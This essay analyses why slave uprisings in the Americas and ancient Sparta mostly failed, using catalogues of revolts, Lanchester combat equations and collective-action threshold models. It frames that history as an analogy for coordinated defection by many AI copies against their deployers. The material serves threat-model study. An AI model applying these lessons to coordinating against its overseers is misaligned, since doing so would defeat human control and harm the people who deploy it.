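# What decides whether subordinated agents overthrow their masters: slave uprisings and coordinated AI defection

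## What counts as a successful uprising, and which cases can test an explanation?

A slave uprising is open collective action by enslaved people to end or escape their masters' control. Uprisings occurred in nearly every society that kept slaves, and nearly all of them failed. These failures are puzzling because the rebels often outnumbered their masters. In British Guiana, on the northern coast of South America, slaves made up 90 percent of the population. Eugene Genovese's *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), a comparative history of revolts across the Americas, puts the ratio of slaves to whites there at between twenty and thirty to one. Thousands of slaves rose in that territory in 1763 and again in 1823, and both uprisings failed. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, a comparable majority destroyed slavery and founded Haiti.

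Subordinated agents are people or systems that work under the command of others who can punish, sell, replace or destroy them. Enslaved people are one example. Coordinated AI defection would also be a revolt by such agents, in which many running copies of AI models act together against the people who deploy them. People who worry about this are drawn to the comparison with slave revolts because slavery left a long record of subordinates who did a society's work, often outnumbered those in command, and tried to revolt against them.

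### Whether a revolt begins and what it wins

An uprising differs from running away alone, working slowly or breaking tools, all of which were far more common. The exact boundary is disputed. David Geggus (2011), in *Slave rebellion during the Age of Revolution*, reserves the term "slave rebellion" for events in which enslaved people were the most important participants. He sets apart risings that drew on organisation, experience and weapons available only outside slavery, and he leaves out the wars of established maroons, people who had escaped slavery and lived in independent armed communities. Most of the successes fall outside his definition, because maroons won the treaties and an army of people whom France had already declared free won Haiti's independence. Applying his definition strictly would leave very few victories to explain. A wider definition includes them but requires comparing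 rebels who started with very different resources.

A condition may explain whether an uprising begins (its onset) without explaining what it wins (its outcome). Geggus knows of more than twenty revolts and conspiracies between 1789 and the early 1830s in which slaves argued that a law had already freed them or cut their working week. One was the Jamaican rising of 1831, which started as a Christmas strike by people convinced that the British king had freed them (Gott 2020, *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery*). Such a rumour could bring out thousands of people in the same week, but it didn't supply them with weapons.

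The chance of winning also affects whether a revolt starts. Genovese argued that slaves in the American South came to see revolt as suicidal and put their effort into other ways of surviving as a people. If he was right, few revolts began where defeat was most certain, and those that did occur tended to be where the odds looked better than usual. Comparing only revolts may then understate how much some conditions help rebels win, because most of the failed revolts had some of those conditions too.

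### Five grades of success

The highest grade is state power, where the former subordinates end up governing the territory. Haiti, independent from 1 January 1804, is the example.

Under recognised autonomy, the old rulers stay in power but make terms with a free community on their territory, as the British did with the Jamaican maroons in 1738–39. Jordan, reviewing Genovese's book in *The New York Review of Books* (1980), noted that the maroons got their independence in exchange for capturing and returning runaway slaves.

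Escape means the rebels get beyond their masters' reach while slavery continues where they left. In November 1841, captives aboard the American brig *Creole* seized the ship and headed for Nassau in the Bahamas, where Britain had abolished slavery.

In a forced reform, the rebels remain subjects of the same government but make it change the law. About 8,000 slaves rose up on the Danish island of St. Croix in July 1848. Denmark had announced that it would end slavery in 1859, and the uprising brought the date forward by eleven years.

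The lowest grade of success is none, as in the Jamaican revolt of 1760. Four hundred people from a dozen plantations began it and thousands soon joined, according to Gott's *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean* (2020). The fighting lasted months and killed 60 whites and 400 rebels, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Resistance and rebellions in the Caribbean* (2005). The authorities then executed another 100 slaves, and slavery on the island continued for more than seventy years.

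Some historians use a stricter standard. Williams-Myers (1996), in *Slavery, Rebellion, and Revolution in the Americas*, calls Haiti's the only truly successful revolt, because only the rebels there completed the goal of exterminating their oppressors. But many rebels had other goals. Genovese held that until the late eighteenth century they mostly wanted to withdraw from slave society, and that the aim of abolishing slavery altogether emerged with the French and Haitian revolutions. For rebels who wanted to withdraw, a treaty and a tract of mountain land was a complete victory. Geggus doubts that the change was so clear, and thinks Genovese offered no plausible examples of the new kind of revolt beyond Haiti and a 1795 rising at Coro in Venezuela. Since rebels' aims are this hard to recover, it seems safer to judge uprisings by what the rebels gained.

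Forced reform can be hard to identify because it requires a claim about cause. Parliament voted to end slavery in the British colonies in August 1833, some twenty months after the Jamaican rising began, and historians still argue over how much the rising contributed to the vote. Geggus thinks the British antislavery campaign followed a timetable set in Britain, but he reports that many of his colleagues believe the revolts in Jamaica and in Demerara, part of British Guiana, sped it up. He regards St. Croix and the French island of Martinique, both in 1848, as the clear cases. In both, the government had already decided on abolition and the rebels brought the date forward, in Martinique by about three months.

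The grade can also depend on when one judges the outcome. Palmares, a confederation of settlements founded by runaway slaves in north-eastern Brazil, would have earned a far higher grade in 1678 than in 1695. It held out for most of the seventeenth century. In 1678 its supreme chief accepted Portuguese terms that recognised his people's freedom and much of their land. A younger faction killed him and went back to war, and in 1695 a colonial army destroyed Palmares.

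### Genovese's eight conditions

The best-known list of what favoured revolt comes from Genovese, who wanted to explain why the American South had fewer and smaller revolts than the Caribbean and Brazil. He named eight conditions:

- Owners lived elsewhere, and masters and slaves had little culture in common, so that few personal ties or customary obligations stood between them.
- Economic distress and famine made people desperate.
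- Slaves lived in large units, typically estates of one or two hundred people as in the sugar colonies, where leaders could emerge and plans could mature more easily than on a holding of twenty.
- The ruling class split, either through war between slaveholding powers or through conflict inside one of them, and slaves could exploit the opening.
- Blacks heavily outnumbered whites.
- African-born slaves outnumbered creoles, meaning slaves born in the Americas. Genovese credited newly arrived Africans with the most dramatic insurrections.
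- The social structure left room for black leaders who did not depend on the masters.
- The terrain, such as mountains, forest or swamp, could shelter communities of runaways strong enough to threaten the plantations.

Genovese presented the list "without regard for the presumed importance of one relative to the other". He said that it pointed to a higher probability of revolt, but did not offer it as a set of predictors of victory. He also warned that no model can do more than improve our sense of the probabilities, because slaves anywhere might take up arms at any time. He gave his own counterexamples on hunger. Some of the greatest revolts came while conditions were improving, and no revolt followed when drought and famine killed, by the governor's estimate, almost four thousand slaves in the Cape Verde Islands.

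Other historians have found more exceptions. Geggus points out that the 1791 rising in Saint-Domingue broke out in the most creole part of the colony and had mostly creole leaders. He adds that the three big late revolts in the British Caribbean took place in heavily creole populations. Jordan thought the leadership condition was a catch-all that overlapped with several others, and observed that the Carolina and Georgia low country had most of the conditions but only one major revolt.

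Anyone who uses the list to explain victories is therefore using it for a purpose its author did not intend. Some items might still help explain them. Mountains that shelter runaways before a revolt also shelter fighters during one. Absentee ownership is less likely to help, since it may breed resentment but has no obvious benefit for an army in the field. The item about the ruling class combines two conditions that a test has to separate. One is war against a foreign power, which can fill a colony with soldiers. The other is elite division, meaning open conflict among those who rule, so that some stop defending the order or seek the subordinates' help.

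### The catalogues and what is wrong with them

When Geggus wrote, he knew of no attempt at a complete census of slave revolts in the Americas. Several partial lists exist, and they count different things.

Herbert Aptheker's *American Negro Slave Revolts* (1943), which attacked the myth of the docile slave, found records of about 250 revolts and conspiracies in North America. According to PBS's *Did African-American Slaves Rebel?*, he included an event if it involved at least ten participants, apparently aimed at freedom, and was described in a contemporary source as an uprising, a plot or something equivalent. Other scholars have found as many as 313. Critics have long complained that some of Aptheker's sources are flimsy, and his total mixes plots with fighting. Geggus drew on Aptheker's work selectively for his own list of roughly 180 incidents across the Americas from 1776 to 1848, 25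 of them in the United States. He calls his list a minimum. Most of the incidents were small. Only eight or nine revolts involved a thousand slaves or more, all of them in the West Indies and the Guianas. In North America, only the Louisiana rising of 1811 mobilised more than a hundred.

Taylor's *If We Must Die* (2009) examines nearly five hundred revolts aboard slave ships (493 between 1509 and 1865, according to the book's entry in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*). Crews crushed most of them quickly, but some lasted for days or weeks, and occasionally the captives took the vessel and regained their freedom. These revolts are particularly useful for studying outcomes because their settings vary much less than those of revolts on land. Taylor suggests that success depended on the ship's location, the timing of the revolt and the involvement of women and children.

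Craton's *Testing the Chains* (1982, reissued 2009) includes a chronology of resistance in the British West Indies from 1638 to 1837. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* gives a separate count of about 70 planned rebellions in British colonies between 1649 and 1833. The sizes of uprisings are less certain than their dates. Craton estimated that 60,000 slaves took part in the Jamaican rising of 1831, while the historian Anthony Synnott put the figure at 18,000.

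Three biases affect all of this material. The first is that masters and their officials wrote nearly everything that survives. *Reading the rebels*, Zacek's study of the British Leeward Islands, describes an almost complete lack of texts by the slaves themselves. Record-keeping also varied by place. Geggus lists 25 incidents for the United States and 27 for Brazil, and he attributes the similar totals to the greater supply of American newspapers. Genovese allowed that the authorities may have suppressed evidence of some revolts but doubted that they could have hidden large ones, so the missing incidents are probably small. Some may also have been successful, because a crushed revolt led to trials, executions and compensation for the owners, all of which left records, while a party that escaped would have left far fewer.

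Historians also know some plots only from confessions, many of which interrogators obtained by torture. In *The World That Fear Made*, Sharples found that officials in British North America and the Caribbean investigated dubious rumours of revolt twice as often as slaves rose. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's summary of the book, he suggests that officials manipulated the confessions to suit their own purposes. On Nevis in 1725, the governor jailed ten alleged conspirators and sentenced two more to burn to death. The evidence was a chain of hearsay, and none of the prisoners confessed. Zacek thinks the plot may have existed only in the planters' fears or the slaves' dreams.

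The fiercest argument is about Denmark Vesey, a free black carpenter in Charleston, South Carolina. The authorities executed 35 people over his supposed conspiracy of 1822. According to *Foreshadowing Vesey*, Richard Wade and Michael Johnson doubt that there was any conspiracy, while Robert Paquette and Douglas Egerton point to confessions that the convicted men made after their trials. Suspicion can go too far, and Paquette's research removed most of the earlier doubts about a Cuban conspiracy of 1843. Still, counting an invented plot adds a failure that never happened. Even a real plot that someone betrayed before the uprising began is poor evidence of how the fighting would have gone, though it is good evidence of how hard it was to organise.

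Historians have also given a few famous cases far more attention than the rest. Few people outside the Netherlands and the Caribbean have heard of the revolts on Curaçao, a small Dutch island that accounts for two of the eight or nine largest on Geggus's list. Fame also distorts explanations. Geggus found historians attributing other revolts, including the Jamaican rising of 1831, to Haiti's example where evidence for the link seems to be lacking. An explanation built from the Haitian story will fit Haiti, so it is informative only if the same factors were missing where rebels lost.

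### The main cases

The table leaves out plots that never reached open action. It covers only slavery in the Americas, apart from Spartacus's war in Roman Italy. The dates for the maroons of Jamaica and Suriname are those of their treaties.

| Date | Place | Grade of success |
|---|---|---|
| 73–71 BC | Italy (Spartacus) | None |
| c. 1605–1695 | Palmares, Brazil | Escape for some ninety years, with a short-lived treaty in 1678; then none |
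| 1733–34 | St. John, Danish West Indies | None |
| 1738–39 | Jamaica (maroons) | Recognised autonomy |
| 1739 | Stono, South Carolina | None, though a few rebels may have escaped |
| 1760–61 | Jamaica (Tacky's Revolt) | None |
| 1760s | Suriname (maroons) | Recognised autonomy |
| 1763–64 | Berbice, later part of British Guiana | None |
| 1791–1804 | Saint-Domingue (Haiti) | State power |
| 1795 | Curaçao | None |
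| 1811 | Louisiana | None |
| 1816 | Barbados | None |
| 1823 | Demerara, later part of British Guiana | None, or forced reform (disputed) |
| 1831 | Southampton County, Virginia (Nat Turner) | None |
| 1831–32 | Jamaica | Forced reform (disputed) |
| 1835 | Salvador, Brazil | None |
| 1841 | The brig *Creole* | Escape |
| 1848 | Martinique | Forced reform |
| 1848 | St. Croix | Forced reform |

Rebels took state power in only one case, which is too few to build a theory on. It is more useful to compare a success and a failure in the same place. Jamaica had a large black majority, sugar estates and British rule in both 1738 and 1760. The maroons were about to get a treaty in 1738, but the plantation slaves lost in 1760, so none of those conditions alone can explain the different outcomes.

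Such pairs are hard to compare because the earlier case can change the later one. The treaties made former rebels allies of the colonial government, or at least neutral. When a new rebellion broke out in Suriname in 1772, the maroons who had already made peace probably sympathised with it, but they kept to their treaties and stayed out. Genovese thought that if they had joined, Suriname might have had a revolution like Saint-Domingue's, only earlier.

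## Did outnumbering the masters decide the outcome?

One reason to think numbers mattered is that the largest revolts in the Americas all took place where slaves were the overwhelming majority. In the American South, by contrast, whites were a majority in every state except South Carolina and Mississippi, and even there black people were less than 60 percent of the population, as Jordan pointed out in *The New York Review of Books*. A large majority can lose many fighters and carry on, and it can threaten more plantations at once than the masters can guard. Many masters also believed that numbers mattered. When slaves rose in the Dutch colony of Berbice in 1763, most of the colonists fled.

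But places with similar ratios had very different histories.

| Place | Subordinates per master | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sparta | About 7 (in the army of 479 BC) | Escape for some rebels in the fifth century BC; freedom for most in 370–369 BC |
| South Carolina and Georgia low country | About 9 | Nothing from the one major revolt |
| Jamaica | About 10 | Treaties for the maroons in 1738–39; defeat in 1760–61; disputed reform after 1831 |
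| Berbice, 1763 | About 14 | Most of the colony for some eight months, then defeat |
| British Guiana as a whole | 20 to 30 | Defeat in 1823, or a disputed reform |

Saint-Domingue's enslaved majority was within the same range. Jamaica's maroons won treaties even though they were far fewer than the plantation rebels who lost in 1760.

Sparta's helots, an unfree population who farmed the land for the Spartan citizens, show the same thing over a longer period. Herodotus reports that seven helots accompanied each Spartan to the battle of Plataea in 479 BC. After an earthquake in the 460s, helots in the region of Messenia revolted and held a mountain for years, until the Spartans let them leave on condition that they never return. Those who stayed behind remained helots for almost another century, until a Theban army invaded. Xenophon writes that in about 399 BC a conspirator named Cinadon asked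 a man to count the people in Sparta's marketplace, where there were about forty Spartans and more than four thousand others. The man informed the authorities, who arrested Cinadon.

### The low country puzzle

Jordan thought Genovese's eight conditions explained the rarity of revolt in the South as a whole better than any earlier account had, but he objected that Genovese never asked why revolts were so rare in the Sea Islands and coastal low country of South Carolina and Georgia. Slaves there outnumbered whites by about nine to one, nearly the Jamaican figure. Plantations were large by southern standards, many wealthy planters spent months of the year elsewhere, and African culture was strong enough that many slaves spoke their own language, Gullah. Genovese himself called the geography favourable. By his conditions, the region should have had more important revolts than anywhere else in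 the United States, except perhaps the Louisiana sugar country. Yet in nearly two hundred years it had only one, the Stono rebellion of 1739, in which Angolans predominated. Jordan didn't count the Vesey conspiracy of 1822 because it was confined to Charleston, where conditions were very different.

One possible reply is that Jordan compared numbers over too small an area. The low country was a strip with a black majority inside a region with a white majority, so armed men could march in from the interior. In Jamaica, most outside help for the masters had to come by sea. Genovese's claim that southern slaves saw revolt as suicidal fits this reply, since people deciding whether to rise would have considered everyone who might come to put them down. He quoted a slave recruit in Missouri who had watched his masters shoot too often to doubt that they could kill him. This reply seems right to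 me as far as it goes, but accepting it means giving up the simple version of the argument from numbers, because the local ratio no longer tells us much.

Another reply is that the ratio had been lopsided for generations, yet by Jordan's own account slaves ran away in appreciable numbers only after federal forces invaded the area during the Civil War. The arrival of an army hostile to the masters was the change. A third, weaker reply is that American slaves were mostly creole by the nineteenth century and therefore less rebellious. This fits the region poorly, given Gullah culture, and the late revolts in the British Caribbean also count against it. Jordan did think creoles' plans were more vulnerable to betrayal, but that would affect a plot's survival more than anyone's desire to rebel.

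### Slave density and revolt in the antebellum South

Finn (2016), in *Essays in Coerced Labor*, looked for such patterns statistically. He coded the incidents in Aptheker's catalogue from 1800 to 1859 as 52 insurrections, 103 conspiracies that ended in convictions, and 63 panics in which whites feared a rising but there is no direct evidence of one. He matched these to county census data, adjusting for changes in county borders, and estimated how county characteristics affected the chance of an incident.

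Finn found little clear effect from the density of a county's slave population. For insurrections, the estimate was positive but not statistically distinguishable from zero. For conspiracies, and for all three kinds of incident combined, it was significant only at the 10 percent level, a loose standard. In a second dataset covering 1840 to 1859, only the combined measure reached that level.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that outnumbering the masters made revolt more likely. There were only 17 insurrections in the later period, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Finn also compared each county with itself in other decades, which removes any permanent difference between counties. That comparison can show whether a county became more rebellious as its slave density rose, but not whether the low country's long-standing slave majority made it more rebellious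 than the hills.

Finn found a stronger relationship with cotton. He used an agronomic model of soil and climate to estimate each county's potential cotton yield, because unrest might have affected actual harvests. For each extra tenth of a tonne per hectare in potential yield, a county was three to five percentage points more likely to have had a revolt at some point in the period, and eleven to fifteen points more likely to have had a conspiracy. Revolts were also more common in years when cotton prices were high. Finn's explanation is that cotton work was especially harsh and that masters drove slaves harder when the crop paid well.

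His results for cities are less consistent. Being ten miles closer to a major southern city was associated with about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a conspiracy, but there was no clear effect on revolts in the same model. In a different model, of how long counties went without a revolt, revolts were more common near cities. The estimated effect ranged from about 1 percent to 33 percent per mile depending on which other variables Finn included, so its size is unreliable. A county's own urban population made no detectable difference. Cities also had more police, so some of the extra conspiracies may reflect closer surveillance.

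All of these estimates are about whether a revolt began. Almost none of the revolts in the data gained anything, so the data cannot show what helped rebels win. A larger group also did not always make a revolt more likely, since larger groups of captives aboard slave ships revolted less.

### Berbice, 1763–64

Berbice is a better test of whether numbers decided the outcome, because the rebels there did manage to use theirs. According to *Dodging Rebellion* (Kars, 2016), the colony had close to 5,000 enslaved people of African descent, 300 enslaved Amerindians and 350 Europeans. The plantations lay along two rivers, and most held fewer than fifty slaves. Epidemics had weakened the colonial government, and the Seven Years' War had disrupted food supplies.

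The rising began on a few plantations on 27 February 1763. Militia officers and officials abandoned their posts, ignoring the governor's calls to resist. At Peereboom plantation, a group of Europeans negotiated a safe retreat, but rebels attacked them as they boarded their boats and killed about forty. The Dutch then gave up their main fort and the capital and hurried to the coast, where most of them left the colony.

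At the end of March the governor, Simon van Hoogenheim, sailed back upriver with the few colonists who remained and a hundred soldiers from neighbouring Suriname. They dug in at a plantation called Dageraad. The Dutch were now more heavily outnumbered than before the revolt, because most of the colonists had gone. The rebels made two large attacks on Dageraad, and Dutch artillery helped defeat both. Another 200 soldiers and sailors arrived from the Dutch island of St. Eustatius. For months afterwards neither side could dislodge the other.

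The population figures overstate how many people could fight, or wanted to. Adult men were only about 30 percent of the enslaved people on the plantations owned by the company that ran the colony. Kars also found that many slaves joined neither side. They hid in the woods behind their plantations, moved about in search of food, or worked for whichever side controlled them. The rebels had to police part of the fourteen-to-one majority. They burned the huts and gardens of people who refused to join, forced men to become soldiers, and re-enslaved some of those who resisted.

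The leaders disagreed about how to use their advantage. *The Revolt That Almost Overthrew Slavery* (African American Intellectual History Society), Bram Hoonhout's review of Kars's later book on the rising, describes the dispute. Accara, the military commander, wanted to rely on numbers and win by force, although guns and ammunition were scarce. Coffij, who had taken the title of governor, preferred to negotiate. He proposed dividing the colony in half, with the Dutch keeping the north, and apparently expected both halves to go on producing plantation crops with forced labour. Other rebels wanted to live in seclusion and grow their own food. Van Hoogenheim kept up the correspondence only to gain time.

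By the autumn the rebel coalition had split, partly along ethnic lines. Opponents overthrew Coffij, who killed himself, and a recently arrived African named Atta took over. The first few hundred soldiers from the Netherlands arrived in November and drove people from the plantations and their food gardens. Amerindian allies of the Dutch blocked the routes inland, so the rebels couldn't build new villages out of reach. By early 1764 rebel factions were fighting each other as well as the Dutch.

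The main body of 600 more Dutch troops arrived at the start of 1764, but it could do little except relieve exhausted soldiers because the rebels had already scattered into small bands. The Dutch needed about six more months to subdue the last of them. In Commonplace's *opting out*, Kars says the whole rebellion lasted eighteen months.

At the end of 1764, only 3,370 slaves and 116 colonists remained. The Dutch had executed 128 people. *Grote slavenopstand 1763*, a Dutch history of the slave ship *Unity*, puts the number of enslaved people killed at more than 1,800. Kars's figures show a smaller total fall in population, even though that fall includes deaths from hunger and disease. Estimates of the starting population also vary, from 4,200 to 5,000 in History Today's *The Berbice Rebellion*, so the exact toll is uncertain.

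### How much is a tenfold majority worth?

The failure at Dageraad raises the question of how much better a small force must be to beat a large one. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published a simple way to answer it during the First World War, using equations that describe how two forces reduce each other's numbers. The version here follows *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005), with the variables renamed for rebels and masters.

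Let R be the number of rebels and M the number of masters' troops. Let r be the rate at which one rebel puts enemies out of action, and m the same rate for one of the masters' troops. If everyone can aim at an enemy and fire, each side loses people at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting:

dR/dt = −mM

dM/dt = −rR

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives rR dR = mM dM. Integrating both sides gives

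rR² − mM² = constant.

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so the rebels' numbers can't reach zero first. If it is negative, the masters win. A side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law. With ten rebels to each of the masters' troops, R² is a hundred times M², so the masters must be a hundred times as effective per person to match the rebels.

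The square law assumes that the larger side can bring all its people to bear at once. With spears or machetes, only a few attackers can reach each defender. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) describes such fighting as a series of one-on-one duels. The same result holds when both sides fire blindly into an area, because a bigger force also presents more targets. In the form that *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives for unaimed fire, each side's losses depend on both numbers multiplied together:

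dR/dt = −mRM

dM/dt = −rRM

Dividing one equation by the other now gives dR/dM = m/r, so rR − mM stays constant. This is the linear law, because the numbers on each side are not squared. A tenfold advantage in effectiveness cancels a tenfold majority. At Berbice, where the masters were outnumbered fourteen to one, they would have needed to be about fourteen times as effective to break even under the linear law, and about two hundred times under the square law.

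The linear law suits most slave revolts better, since rebels usually had few guns and fought in scattered groups. Dividing a force also reduces the advantage of numbers, even when everyone can aim. MacKay shows that if the smaller side can fight a larger force in N equal parts, one after another, the larger side's strength falls by a factor of N. If rebels outnumbered troops ten to one but fought in ten equal groups, one after another, the troops would again need to be only ten times as effective to stop them. Troops with muskets and cannon behind earthworks could plausibly have been ten times as effective as people with blades and little ammunition, but a hundredfold advantage is much harder to believe.

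MacKay also considers a case closer to Dageraad, in which a huge, poorly armed force attacks a small, highly effective one. The defenders find targets easily, while most of the attackers can't fight effectively. He finds that the linear law can then apply to at least the early stages, even when the defenders use aimed fire.

In a variant that Seymour Deitchman proposed for ambushes, a small hidden force can beat a much larger one because it aims at exposed enemies who can only fire back into the area where it is hiding. This helps explain how small groups of maroons in mountains or forest could hold off colonial troops, and why rebels who left cover to storm a fortified plantation did badly.

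None of this can predict a particular battle. MacKay reports that the equations fit real battles poorly, and that researchers who fit the exponents to data get enormously varied results. One analysis of a range of battles implies an exponent of 0.7, which would let a fivefold advantage offset being outnumbered ten to one. Those battles were between armies, so the figure may not apply to slave revolts.

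### Popular support and outside help

Lanchester's equations also leave out noncombatants, who mattered a great deal in Berbice. *Lanchester Theory and the Fate of Armed Revolts* (Atkinson, Gutfraind and Kress, 2011) models two forces competing for control of a population. Some people support the rebels and the rest support the regime, and each force fights better where the locals support it. In the basic version, the initial sizes of the two forces don't affect the outcome, which depends on how the population divides and how effectively each force fights on friendly and hostile ground.

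Suppose slaves outnumber masters ten to one and all of them support the rebels, so that the rebels have the support of ten-elevenths of the colony's people. The rebels then win outright if the masters are less than ten times as good at recovering friendly areas as the rebels are at capturing them. If half of the slaves side with the masters instead, that threshold falls to about 0.8, so the rebels would have to be better at taking the masters' ground than the masters were at recovering it. The model shows how quickly divided loyalties can reduce the advantage of a numerical majority, though it has no neutral people and so can't fully represent those who hid from both sides.

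The model also allows a lasting stalemate in which each side holds most of its friendly areas, somewhat like the situation under the maroon treaties. In the model, if an outside force that doesn't weaken fights directly for one side, that side cannot lose, and with enough outside force it can win with little popular support. Weapons and training alone don't guarantee this. In Berbice, only the Dutch had troops coming from abroad, and Hoonhout contrasts the rebels' isolation with the foreign allies that Toussaint Louverture later had in Saint-Domingue. The assumption that outside troops don't weaken overstates Dutch strength, because the Dutch soldiers were exhausted by early 1764.

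Atkinson and colleagues had no reliable data to test their model. In June 2011 they thought a long stalemate was the most likely outcome in Libya, but rebels took Tripoli that August. Their model is more useful for showing which factors can matter than for predicting who will win.

In another version, people shift their support towards whichever side seems to be winning. The stalemate then becomes unstable, and early gains or losses can lead to more. This happened to some extent in Berbice, where people surrendered in growing numbers as hunger spread and the Dutch advanced. Two of the original rebel leaders, Gousarie van Oosterleek and Accara van de Brandwacht (a different man from the military commander), began catching fugitives for the Dutch. According to Hoonhout, they brought in about six hundred people, many more than the Amerindian groups did.

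## How did captives organise when each had reason to hold back or inform?

The people in Berbice who hid in the woods from both armies had sensible reasons. A rebel victory would rid them of the Dutch whether or not they had fought, but if the rebels lost, those who had fought would suffer most. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. Everyone gains if enough people act, but each person does better by leaving the risk to others, so a revolt that nearly everyone wants may never start.

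### Why willing people stayed put

Leeson, in *Rational Choice, Round Robin, and Rebellion*, works through the problem for British merchant sailors of the early eighteenth century who wanted to overthrow violent captains. His reasoning applies to enslaved people too, with some changes. Suppose a revolt succeeds with probability P if everyone takes part, and that one person's absence lowers this to P − c. Success is worth B to each person, and punishment after a failed revolt costs each rebel L. Someone who joins can expect PB − (1 − P)L. Someone who stays out can expect (P − c)B, because he shares the freedom if the others win and avoids punishment if they lose. Joining is the better choice only if

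c ≥ (1 − P)L / B.

Suppose a successful revolt would free every captive, but only those who joined would be punished if it failed. If the revolt has an 80 percent chance of success with one captive's help, and failure is as bad for that captive as success is good, joining is worthwhile only if the captive's help accounts for at least 20 of those percentage points. One of four conspirators might make that much difference, but one of 200 captives could not. The temptation to let others do the fighting is called free riding.

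Other people would gladly fight if they knew that their companions would too. Their difficulty is doubt. Leeson imagines two sailors who each get F if both rebel and S if they stay out. A sailor who rebels alone gets D, the worst result. If a sailor thinks the other will rebel with probability q, rebelling is better when qF + (1 − q)D is greater than S, which means

q > (S − D) / (F − D).

With F at 10, S at 1 and D at −10, he has to be more than 55 percent sure of the other man. If the captain tortures lone rebels so badly that D falls to −90, he has to be more than 91 percent sure. So when masters tortured captured rebels in public, they took revenge and also made everyone who watched need to be surer of the others before rebelling.

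Someone also has to start the revolt. A leader gains no more from success than a follower does, but usually suffers a worse punishment if the revolt fails. The extra punishment a leader can expect is the probability of failure (1 − P) multiplied by the difference between the two punishments, so leading is least attractive when the revolt is most likely to fail.

These fears were well founded. In 1721 a captive named Tomba planned a rising aboard the English slave ship *Robert*, off the African coast, with three or four of his strongest countrymen. When the time came, only one of the men and a woman followed him on deck. According to John Atkins, a naval surgeon who recorded the story, the captain whipped and cut Tomba and the other man but spared their lives because they would sell for a high price. The captain tortured the woman to death and killed three people who had supported the plan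 without fighting, so some followers were punished more harshly than the leader, even though they had stayed below deck.

Masters often punished slaves who had done nothing, and the Berbice rebels burned the huts of those who refused to join them. Both practices reduced the advantage of waiting, which weakens the free-riding argument because it assumes that people who stay out are safe. Once a revolt had started, doubt that it would succeed was probably a bigger obstacle than the hope of gaining freedom without taking part.

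### The crowd of 100

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much can depend on a few people when everyone is watching everyone else. He gives each person a threshold, the number of others that person must see acting before joining in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds running from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

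If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would probably call the first crowd radicals and the second respectable people watching a lone troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

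Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. Everyone whose threshold is r(t) or lower has joined by the next step, so r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The movement stops growing when F(r) = r, which happens at 1 percent in the altered crowd.

A quiet plantation is therefore little guide to how much its people wanted freedom, and a revolt does not prove that conditions there were unusually bad. Zacek found a surprisingly large number of individual acts of open resistance in the legislative and plantation records of the Leeward Islands after the alleged plot of 1725, although many of those who resisted were killed for it. Many people there were evidently willing to take risks, but a rising needed many to take them at the same time.

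Granovetter assumed that people know their thresholds exactly and never act early. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, relaxed this by having a person with threshold T act with probability 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where L is the percentage of the group already acting and m controls how closely people stick to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, people depart from Granovetter's rule about 3 percent of the time on average. But someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one rioter has a 45 percent chance of joining anyway, so the gap in the altered crowd no longer has to stop the riot. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made outcomes less sensitive to the exact mix of people. It could also start a movement in a group with no natural instigator, and the effects were stronger in larger groups.

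The model fits the start of many slave revolts, which Genovese's *From Rebellion to Revolution* describes as more or less spontaneous acts of desperation over extreme severity, hunger or the sudden withdrawal of a privilege. A person who hit back at an overseer without planning to could become the instigator everyone else had been waiting for. The model fits less well afterwards, because it lets people drop out again, and a slave who had struck an overseer usually couldn't. It also assumes that everyone can see how many others have joined, which people on separate plantations could not. Rebels so often set fire to cane fields and buildings partly because people miles away could see a large fire and know that the rising had begun.

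### Revolts aboard slave ships

Free riding should be worse in a large group, where each person matters less. Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, tested this on the Atlantic crossing from Africa to the Americas, using data on voyages from 1750 to 1775 (5,946 of them, according to PsyPost). They found that revolts were more likely on ships with fewer captives and fewer male captives. They also argued from historical and archival documents that captives who shared a language and culture revolted more often. These documents described captains buying people from different regions to make cooperation harder.

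Larger ships did not have more revolts, even though they carried more potential fighters. Marcum and Skarbek argued that this was because people in smaller groups could watch one another and press waverers to take part. They concluded that this ability mattered more than social, religious and political conditions in the captives' home regions.

The result covers only whether a revolt began, so it cannot show that small groups were better at taking a ship once fighting started. They may have been, since the ships that Africans are known to have captured carried about 157 captives on average, compared with about 269 for all ships with a recorded revolt. But captures were rare, and a smaller ship usually had a smaller crew to overcome.

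The pattern could also arise because revolts reduced the number of captives, rather than because smaller groups were more likely to revolt. Slave ships often spent months off the African coast buying captives a few at a time, and many revolts broke out during this period. A ship that suffered a revolt when half full might sail with fewer people than its captain had intended, because some had died or escaped or because he left early. A count taken on arrival would also omit everyone killed in the fighting. On the other hand, time at anchor could hide part of the effect of group size, since captains who wanted more captives usually had to wait longer, which gave the captives more chances to rebel.

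Crews matched their precautions to the danger they expected. They chained the men in pairs and built a wooden wall across the deck, about eight feet high, with guns mounted in it. The wall kept the men away from the stern, where the weapons usually were. Women generally had more freedom of movement. A ship with fewer men might therefore have had more revolts because more of its captives were unchained and close to the weapons, even if free riding was no different. Captains who feared a large group of men could also hire more sailors, which would make revolts less common on big ships.

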